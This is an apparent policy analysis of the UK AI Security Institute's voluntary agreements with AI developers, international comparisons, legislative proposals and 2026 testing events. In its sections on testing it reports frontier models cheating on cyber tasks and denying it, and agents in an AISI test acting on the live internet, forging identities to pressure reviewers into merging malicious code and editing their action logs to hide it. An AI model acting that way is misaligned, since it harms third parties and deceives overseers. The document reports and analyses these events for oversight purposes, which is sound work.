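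Officials would next look for a separate agreement. AISI and the company have their own research memorandum, and confidentiality terms may accompany it. An ordinary confidentiality agreement restricts what AISI may do with the information it receives, but does not usually oblige the company to keep sending more.

AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that giving it that power would take legislation. Regulators can require information for their own purposes. The Information Commissioner can do so for personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, for online services. Neither could order a company to give AISI's testers an unreleased model.

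The government could not easily retaliate by refusing to buy from a company either. The Procurement Act's grounds for excluding a supplier include a threat to national security but not a dispute with AISI, and the memorandum's promise of no disadvantage would make a refusal look worse. Ministers could complain, privately or publicly, or wait.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised less, so they could stop with less embarrassment. Something similar already happened in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. Access resumed after 17 days.

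### If the government buys from a rival

Suppose a department runs a competition for an AI assistant for its staff, and Anthropic beats OpenAI. OpenAI might be disappointed, but DSIT never promised it exclusivity. Their memorandum says they will "identify opportunities" for advanced AI throughout government, and leaves purchasing decisions open. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* noted when the parties signed that the government could still accept a deal on Claude if Anthropic offered one.

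OpenAI would keep the rights of any losing bidder. It could claim that the department had scored the bids wrongly or departed from its published criteria, and the memorandum would not affect that claim. If OpenAI acted within the short standstill period after the award notice, the department could not sign the contract until a court had dealt with the resulting suspension or the parties had settled.

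The government runs more legal risk if it favours a partner than if it doesn't. If a department gave OpenAI a contract without competition and cited the memorandum as the reason, Anthropic could sue under the Procurement Act and would have a good case. So only a competitor of the company that signed a memorandum is likely to bring it into court, as evidence of favouritism.

The government could also get binding promises without a new law by including them in purchase contracts. A department buying a model could require the supplier to let AISI test that model and its later versions, and to report serious faults. These terms would be enforceable, unlike anything in the memoranda, but they would have to be proportionate and relevant to the purchase, and would cover only models that the government buys.

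### Reputation, repeated dealing and the prospect of a law

Companies mostly cooperate with AISI even though the law doesn't make them, and concern for their reputation may be one reason. In 2024 the Commons science committee wanted to use that concern to hold companies to their promises. Wired-Gov reported that the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused testers early access, contrary to what companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit, and to publish the developer's reasons. Ministers instead decline to discuss AISI's access, so a company that quietly cooperated less would lose standing with a few dozen officials and perhaps nobody else.

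The two sides' need to keep dealing with each other is likely to matter more. A developer releases several models a year and wants AISI's findings on each, as well as sales to government and a say when ministers make policy. Breaking a promise over one model would put those benefits at risk. But the government has just as much to lose. AISI needs access to the next model, which gives it a reason not to criticise the company that makes it. Engadget suspected that OpenAI would also gain because regulators who depended on its tools might favour it in policy decisions.

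The prospect of regulation also gives companies a good reason to keep voluntary testing going, as long as they believe a law will follow if it breaks down. A record of cooperation is their best argument that no law is needed. If ministers firmly rule out legislation, they give up some of this pressure. Since 2024, British ministers have gone back and forth on whether to legislate.

All of this assumes the company is free to choose. The events of September 2026 showed that a company's reputation in London matters little against a request from the government of the country where it is headquartered.

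### Similar agreements in the United States, Australia and Canada

The American agreements are closest in form to the British ones but stronger on testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the US government's AI safety institute in August 2024, covering access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's memoranda had by then been renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. The government can evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

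So the American agreements say plainly that the government will test models before release, which is the most obvious omission from the British texts. They also show that a memorandum gives little protection against a change of government. A new administration renamed the institute and reopened the terms, and the companies went along. Neither the Commerce Department's announcement nor Axios mentions a penalty for refusing. The American government has less need of one because it has many other ways to put pressure on companies based in its territory.

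Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026, resembles the company's British one, including in its use of Anthropic's data on how people use AI. It provides for technical exchanges between Anthropic and Australia's safety institute but does not promise access to models (Australian Government, 2026). Anthropic firmly promised to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres, and its British memorandum contains no firm promise of that kind. The Australian Government separately described such deals as "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements" and said it was open to similar ones with other companies.

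The Australian clause on legal status is better than the British one because it rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and "regulatory decisions". The three British texts are neutral only about purchases. Nobody has shown that DSIT offered any company gentler regulation, and a non-binding document could not have secured it. But the British government was considering a law on frontier AI while its ministers were signing memoranda with the companies it would cover, and a line ruling out preferential regulatory treatment would have been easy to add.

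Canada's August 2025 memorandum with Cohere has a different purpose. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) lists its aims as exploring uses of AI across government and building a domestic industry that can export. The aims do not include model testing, and the announcement does not mention enforcement or exit. One of the two ministers who signed the memorandum was responsible for public procurement, and he hoped it would help make his government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions". British ministers have carefully avoided such language about a single supplier, perhaps because their main partners are foreign.

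### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union relies on a law, the AI Act, which covers every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it agrees. All such companies must keep technical documentation. The Act sets further duties for the most powerful models, which it presumes to include any that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Companies must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025.

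The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the company's interface or, if needed, to source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

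| | Parties | Access to models | Enforcement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK memoranda (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | DSIT and one company each | "Priority technical access" for AISI in Google DeepMind's only | None in court | Either side at any time; Google DeepMind's lapses after 36 months |
| US testing agreements | CAISI and five developers | Evaluation before and after release | No announced penalty | No announced terms |
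| Australia and Anthropic | Industry department and the company | Technical exchanges, no promise of access | None; the parties intend no legal effect | Either side at any time |
| Canada and Cohere | Two ministers and the company | None announced | None announced | No announced terms |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and every provider on the EU market | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | Fines, orders, restriction or withdrawal of a model | Leave the EU market |

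The EU has far stronger enforcement than the UK's voluntary system, but it may well get access to models later, because the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission has no general right to test each new model in the weeks before its release. Companies have often given AISI this access voluntarily, but AISI cannot count on getting it.

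A company can also escape the Act by keeping a model out of the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 11% of model releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain had no law on frontier models. Other British laws may explain some of the 7%, and so may ordinary commercial choices. The gap of four percentage points is a rough upper estimate of the share of releases delayed or withheld in the EU because of the AI Act itself. It can't show much about the effect of the Commission's enforcement powers, which are too new.

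### Proposals for a British law

The government that signed the memoranda had earlier planned to legislate. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that ministers agreed AI-specific legislation was necessary. They promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing, though the stated aim for AISI was still to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

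The emphasis had changed by July 2025, when the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute (AISI) statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Health regulators, for example, would oversee a hospital's use of AI. Narayan gave much the same answer in April 2026, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, and described AISI's job as building the evidence. The approach makes sense for most AI products, but it does less about a risk that comes from the model itself, such as help with a cyber-attack, where there may be no regulated user.

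Pressure for binding rules grew during 2026. In a Lords debate in June, a peer who wanted AI principles in statute quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a September letter from the House of Commons, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in. Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

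The government put its response into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and deals mainly with the security of essential services. In August ministers proposed a power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a particular technology supplier. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported that ministers could use the power without publicly identifying the supplier. Such an order could in principle keep an AI model out of the power grid, but it would not let anyone test the model.

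In October the government turned to AI directly. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports AISI's existence, since the institute has the expertise that inspectors need, but AISI lacks the right of entry that the factory inspectors had. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, more cautiously proposed exploring changes to the bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

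Accounts of the amendment that followed differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described one tabled on 19 October as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to come. Smith described what appears to be the same amendment as a new clause giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise refusal. Both accounts may be right if ministers mean to use a wide power narrowly. On Smith's reading, the bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. This would regulate frontier AI indirectly, and much would depend on the secondary legislation. On 28 November, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications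 challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was still going through Parliament.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want much more than voluntary cooperation. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. A month later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a statutory power to get access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and any power to halt a release. The committee praised AISI's work but argued that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action "when public and company safety assessments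 differ".

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. His main reason, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), was that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. He also said that frontier development is concentrated in the US and China, which limits what any domestic law can do (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The committee accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction but disagrees with Reynolds about what follows from this.

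Reynolds has a point about leverage. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a company facing a demanding British test could release its model there late or not at all. A law would not have helped much in September 2026, since a company caught between a British statute and a White House request would probably have followed the request and delayed its British release. But a British law could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, so that a company that refused would lose customers as well as goodwill.

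But the argument about access also counts against the present system, because voluntary cooperation has already failed to guarantee access. Nor does the argument apply to some of the committee's proposals. A duty to report serious incidents, or protection for whistleblowers, would give a company little reason to keep a model out of the country, and companies selling in Europe already have to report serious incidents there.

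Another objection to giving AISI legal powers is that developers may talk more freely to researchers than to inspectors who can fine them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for this reason that AISI should become independent but should not become a regulator. It also favours a narrow, flexible law on frontier safety. Both are possible if Parliament gives the legal powers to another body and AISI supplies the technical evidence. Companies might still be less open with AISI if they know that body could use its evidence, but this seems the most promising design, and it addresses the worry about AISI's independence without relying entirely on companies' goodwill.

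For now, the government is mainly pursuing an international agreement. In its answer to Reed and Elmore's exchange of 3 December, the Foreign Office cited the prime minister's call for countries to agree on four "key guardrails" and his plan to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Until such an agreement exists or Parliament acts, AISI will keep testing models by permission of the companies that make them.

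## What the security research and model testing have produced

AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI models by the summer of 2026, according to DSIT's (2026) annual report for 2025 to 2026. DSIT added that the institute had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI contain no promise of access to models, so the terms of access are probably in those agreements. AISI needs no agreement to test open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it can download them.

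### How a joint test works

The developer and AISI agree before a test what the testers may use, which can be much more than a customer gets. Between May and August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI supplied unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and a view of its internal monitoring systems. Testers can use a model without guardrails to learn how much dangerous help it could give if the safeguards failed, then test the protected version to see how hard it is to make them fail. Anthropic similarly gave British and American testers access "at various stages of model development", under an arrangement that began as occasional consultation.

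AISI's testers then check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network. They attack the safeguards to see whether a determined user could get the model's help anyway. They also put models in situations where sabotage is possible and watch what happens. By July 2026 they were also attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies run internally.

When the testers find a weakness, they report it to the developer. The developer's engineers try to fix it, and the testers try again. OpenAI calls these cycles "rapid feedback loops". In the 2025 exercise, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. The company responded with engineering fixes, better enforcement of its policies and extra training for its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

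In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out two aims for this work in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It wanted to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. These aims can conflict slightly, because testers who have spent months helping a company improve its safeguards also have to tell ministers how good those safeguards are.

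Publication is the last step, and AISI and the companies publish only part of what they find. They describe working methods for defeating safeguards only in general terms, because the details would help attackers. They publish much more about what models can do.

### Hacking tests on Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed published results are about hacking. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful for general release, and published the results later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first part of the evaluation used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

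Each of those challenges tests a single skill, whereas a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the range's office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

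AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its ranges had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. It also expected the model to score higher with more computing power.

A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested at about the same time, was the second model to complete one of the ranges.

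Tests like these have changed the government's view of how fast AI is advancing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well. Officials could have learned some of this from the companies' own announcements, but AISI can compare models and track the trend better than any single company because it gives the same tests to every developer's models.

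### Cheating, and a test that went wrong

In July 2026 AISI published a study of whether models cheat in such tests, for instance by getting the answer in a way the task doesn't allow. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. This matters for the hacking scores too, because testers who miss the cheating overrate a model's ability to do the task as set. They also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated if it lies about it.

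A few days later one of AISI's own tests went badly wrong. From 25 July the institute ran several models through two kinds of cyber range, 122 runs in all. The figures come from 吕 (2026), in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In ten of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI recorded 19 such incidents, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (That doesn't make Mythos 5 eight times worse, since the comparison depends on how many runs each model had.)

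In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who review the project's code, created several false identities and pressed the reviewers to approve the change. When they questioned it, the agent edited the record of its actions to look harmless. One reviewer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. Agents also sent files to real people and tried to persuade them to run the contents.

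AISI disclosed all this on 4 August, and the trade press covered it, including Muncaster (2026) in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. As is standard in such tests, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' safety classifiers. Ordinary users don't get models in that state. The agents had not broken out of a sealed environment, and AISI accepted that its own design choices had contributed to their behaviour. Even so, AISI said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

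Anthropic responded that it was helping AISI gather details of the incident and was reviewing Claude's reasoning records to find out why the model had acted as it did. AISI then tightened the security of its testing and built a simulation of the same kind of attack, before publishing its own investigation on 23 October. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack more often than the company's earlier models had.

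Google DeepMind made the firmest promise of access in any of the memoranda, but it hardly appears in this work, and the public can see least about its models. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026, names models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers in its titles and summaries, but no version of Gemini. AISI does test Google DeepMind's models, so it presumably publishes the results without naming the company or keeps them private.

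### Who counted the "dozens" of fixes

The government's main evidence that testing makes models safer is Narayan's statement to Parliament on 18 March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "dozens" of problems before releasing their models. He didn't say who had counted them, over what period, or whether he meant dozens each or in total. Nine days later, in another answer published by Parallel Parliament, he wrote "a large number" instead.

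Cavanaugh and Camilleri link to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 as their source for writing that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but the performance report within it contains no count of vulnerabilities or fixes. There, DSIT mentions the 30 models, the access agreements, the size of the technical staff and AISI's £240 million budget. It picks out as a key achievement the Frontier AI Trends Report, a public summary of two years of testing. DSIT's numerical indicator for the part of its work that includes AISI is the share of adults who have come across potentially harmful material online, which tests of unreleased models can hardly affect.

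The companies' own accounts give the claim some support. If one exercise on one company's defences against one type of misuse produced more than a dozen reports in four months, dozens of fixes across two companies are easy to believe. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also reported that both companies said government researchers had found many previously unknown weaknesses.

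AISI may not have been solely responsible for all of the fixes, and some may have come after release. AISI did the 2025 work jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, described the same improvements as the result of CAISI's research, "completed in partnership with" AISI. OpenAI wrote that the work had led to stronger safeguards for "widely used AI products", which suggests that some of the fixes were to products already released.

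A count also doesn't show how much the fixes mattered. A dozen minor flaws may matter less than one that lets any user switch off the safeguards. AISI could publish a list with the date and severity of each finding, the date of the fix and whether the fix held on retesting. It could wait until the information was no longer useful to attackers, as software companies routinely do. It has relevant experience, having published work with the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025 on adapting software companies' disclosure practices to AI safeguards.

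### Research agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ElevenLabs

AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025, the same day DSIT published its own memorandum with the company. Isaac and Larter presented it as a move from testing into more basic research in three areas.

The first area is monitoring how models reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which may not last. AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already collaborated on a paper that called the method a "new and fragile opportunity".

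The second is the social and emotional effects of AI. Isaac and Larter are interested in models that follow instructions correctly and still harm the user's wellbeing. One example would be a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking for hours because they asked it to.

The third is the economy, where the researchers plan to simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity, to help predict how AI will affect jobs.

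The two sides described the agreement a little differently. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only reasoning and the economy as initial areas, perhaps because the social research was due to start later. It also mentions shared access to "data and ideas", where the company's version has "proprietary models, data and ideas". In the ten months after the signing, no title or summary in the institute's list of posts mentioned joint work with Google DeepMind in any of the three areas. This is weak evidence that little has happened, because research takes time and papers can appear elsewhere.

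Working this closely with a company could make it harder for AISI to judge that company's models. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, raised this concern with William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility. Isaac didn't answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, that no money would change hands and that both sides would publish their results. Those are useful safeguards, but AISI still depends on the company for access to its next model.

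AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced on 5 May 2026, covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. Microsoft has no memorandum with DSIT, and ElevenLabs began its research with AISI before it had one, so a company evidently doesn't need a memorandum to work with the institute.

### Company money for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund run by AISI, began in summer 2025 and supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it had over £27 million by February 2026, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the fund, as do charities and public bodies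 in Britain, Canada and Australia. Researchers get money, computing power, and advice from AISI's scientists.

The grants fund outside research rather than AISI's tests, and £5.6 million is small next to the institute's own budget, so it would be an exaggeration to call this buying influence over test results. But the companies do have some say in what safety research gets done, since a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the project's advisory board. The public probably gets most of the benefit, because alignment research that a company does alone often stays inside the company.

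None of this money depended on a memorandum. OpenAI's doesn't commit it to fund anything, and Microsoft and Amazon gave without having one.

### What the memoranda added

By February 2024, a year before the first memorandum, AISI had started testing models before their release. With its American counterpart, it published pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. Even AISI's unusually deep access to OpenAI's safeguards began in May 2025, two months before Altman signed the company's memorandum. So most of what the government now presents as the results of close partnership either came before the memoranda or continued work that began before them.

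Showing that a memorandum had an effect would require evidence of something that would not have happened without it. The best evidence would be a company giving AISI something it had refused before signing, soon after it signed, while companies without a memorandum kept refusing. Earlier access before each release would also count, as would internal papers that gave the memorandum as the reason for a new project. OpenAI's proposed programme for sharing technical information would be a good test, since the memorandum described it as new. Narayan did not mention the programme when he gave MPs examples of work with the three companies in March 2026.

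Google DeepMind's research memorandum comes closest to passing the test. It was new and widened the work beyond testing, and AISI called it an important part of DSIT's broader partnership with the company. But AISI made its agreement with Microsoft without any such partnership, so it might well have reached an agreement with Google DeepMind without one too.

A memorandum could also help in ways the public can't see. Once a chief executive has signed a promise to work with AISI, a safety researcher inside the company may find it easier to get the testers a model and some engineers' time. I find this plausible, but the help has limits. Anthropic's one firm promise was to continue its research with AISI, and in September 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). My best guess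 is that the memoranda added a little to the research and almost nothing to the testing.

Nearly all the evidence on either side comes from AISI, DSIT or the companies, and all of them benefit if the testing looks successful. AISI deserves some trust, because it has published things that embarrassed its partners and itself, including the July incident. Unpublished work is a harder problem, because outsiders can't tell which models AISI tested without reporting the results, or which findings a developer ignored. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told the prime minister in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence.

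Parliament has not yet filled the gap. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to AISI's director that it had asked for a meeting in July and had not received confirmation until that week.

AISI's most prominent statement of 2026 was a letter from its directors to Andy Burnham, dated 29 November. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read two passages to MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One says that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The Straits Times also quoted AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI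 could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The passages Burnham read don't describe AISI's work with developers, but the one on acceleration covers the same subject as the "indicators of accelerating AI progress" that Google DeepMind had agreed to share. If AISI's evidence came from private exchanges of that kind, the memorandum has been more useful than the published research suggests. But the evidence could equally have come from AISI's own tests or from what the companies had already made public. Burnham then proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories, which none of the memoranda provides for.

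## What happened when the US asked companies to withhold models from UK testers

In September 2026, newspapers reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. This was a new kind of test for the memoranda, because the companies had to choose between the British government and their own. Anthropic, the Cabinet Office and AISI's director said a little publicly, but almost everything else on record comes from the newspapers' unnamed sources.

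### The American restrictions of June 2026

Three months earlier, the US government had begun to control who could use the newest models. In June the Commerce Department placed an export-control order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because, as Jones reported, it feared that users could bypass the models' guardrails. The order cut off foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew both models. In a Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes' notice.

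Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, though Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Washington had used a legal order on one company and a request on the other, and both complied, so any American developer that got a request after June knew that refusing might lead to a legal order.

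In Britain, these restrictions hurt customers more than testers. A minister said in the same Lords debate that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI could also test Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting it to selected American organisations. The US lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. On 3 August Narayan told Sandle of Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that the US was the only other country with such access.

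By then the White House was tightening its control over access to AI models. In July The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most sensitive cyber models. A White House official responded that participation was "voluntary". The administration was also drawing up a framework for vetting new models, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had decided to show the framework only to selected companies. AISI's access therefore already depended partly on US rules that Britain may not have seen, a month before the interruption.

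### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It said in its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organizations" and that the company was coordinating wider access with the US government. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before its release, although comparable American bodies had. Anthropic did not explain why.

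The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the FT's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI until after launch. That is probably wrong, since TIME had reported that Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it in March 2025. The narrower claim that Anthropic had never done this before is consistent with the rest of the record.

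On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. The official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. A model that is good at hacking can find flaws in American networks, and the government presumably wanted time to repair them.

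The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request itself is fairly well established, because people in both governments described it. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed so far.

It is less certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. The senior official called reviewing models first "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as "critical". Perhaps American agencies had finished reviewing Astra in time for AISI to test it, or the White House had not yet made its request to OpenAI.

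Anthropic may also have hesitated to give AISI a stronger model because AISI's tests of Mythos 5 had gone badly wrong on the live internet a few weeks earlier, in late July. Ticong reported that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after those tests. This explanation is conjecture, and although the timing fits both, the White House request is still the more likely one.

### Which models AISI missed

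Only Mythos 5.1 is a well-supported case of a model withheld before release.

| Model | Launch | Did AISI have it before launch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | By June 2026 | Yes | A minister in the Lords |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Unnamed sources; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
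| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Probably not | Press inference from the White House request |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not | Press inference from the White House request |

Kelly (2026) made the connection with the launches of 22 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He treated Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but neither company had confirmed this when he wrote.

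Even with Mythos 5.1, AISI could still test the underlying model after launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, which means they are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, and from then AISI could test it like any other customer. But AISI missed the weeks before launch, when its findings could still have changed the safeguards. It also missed Mythos 5.1 itself, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable 5.1 blocks many requests about hacking and biology.

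This makes the American security argument look weaker. Withholding the less protected version from British government testers might have given US agencies some extra time. But Anthropic was selling the protected version around the world, and Mythos 5.1 also powered Claude Security, which all of Anthropic's enterprise customers could use to find software flaws. Apparently, a British bank could run a product based on the model before AISI could test the model directly.

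Withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI also weakened safety testing. AISI had recorded 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in July, but only Anthropic checked whether the new version still behaved that way. Ticong reported that the company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and warned that the simulation did not predict real behaviour. That is a big improvement if the result is right, but AISI could not test the claim before launch.

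### How London responded

The British government said very little in public. The Cabinet Office said, in a statement quoted by Jones, that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears, which the Financial Times attributed to British officials, of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related worry in the UK that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

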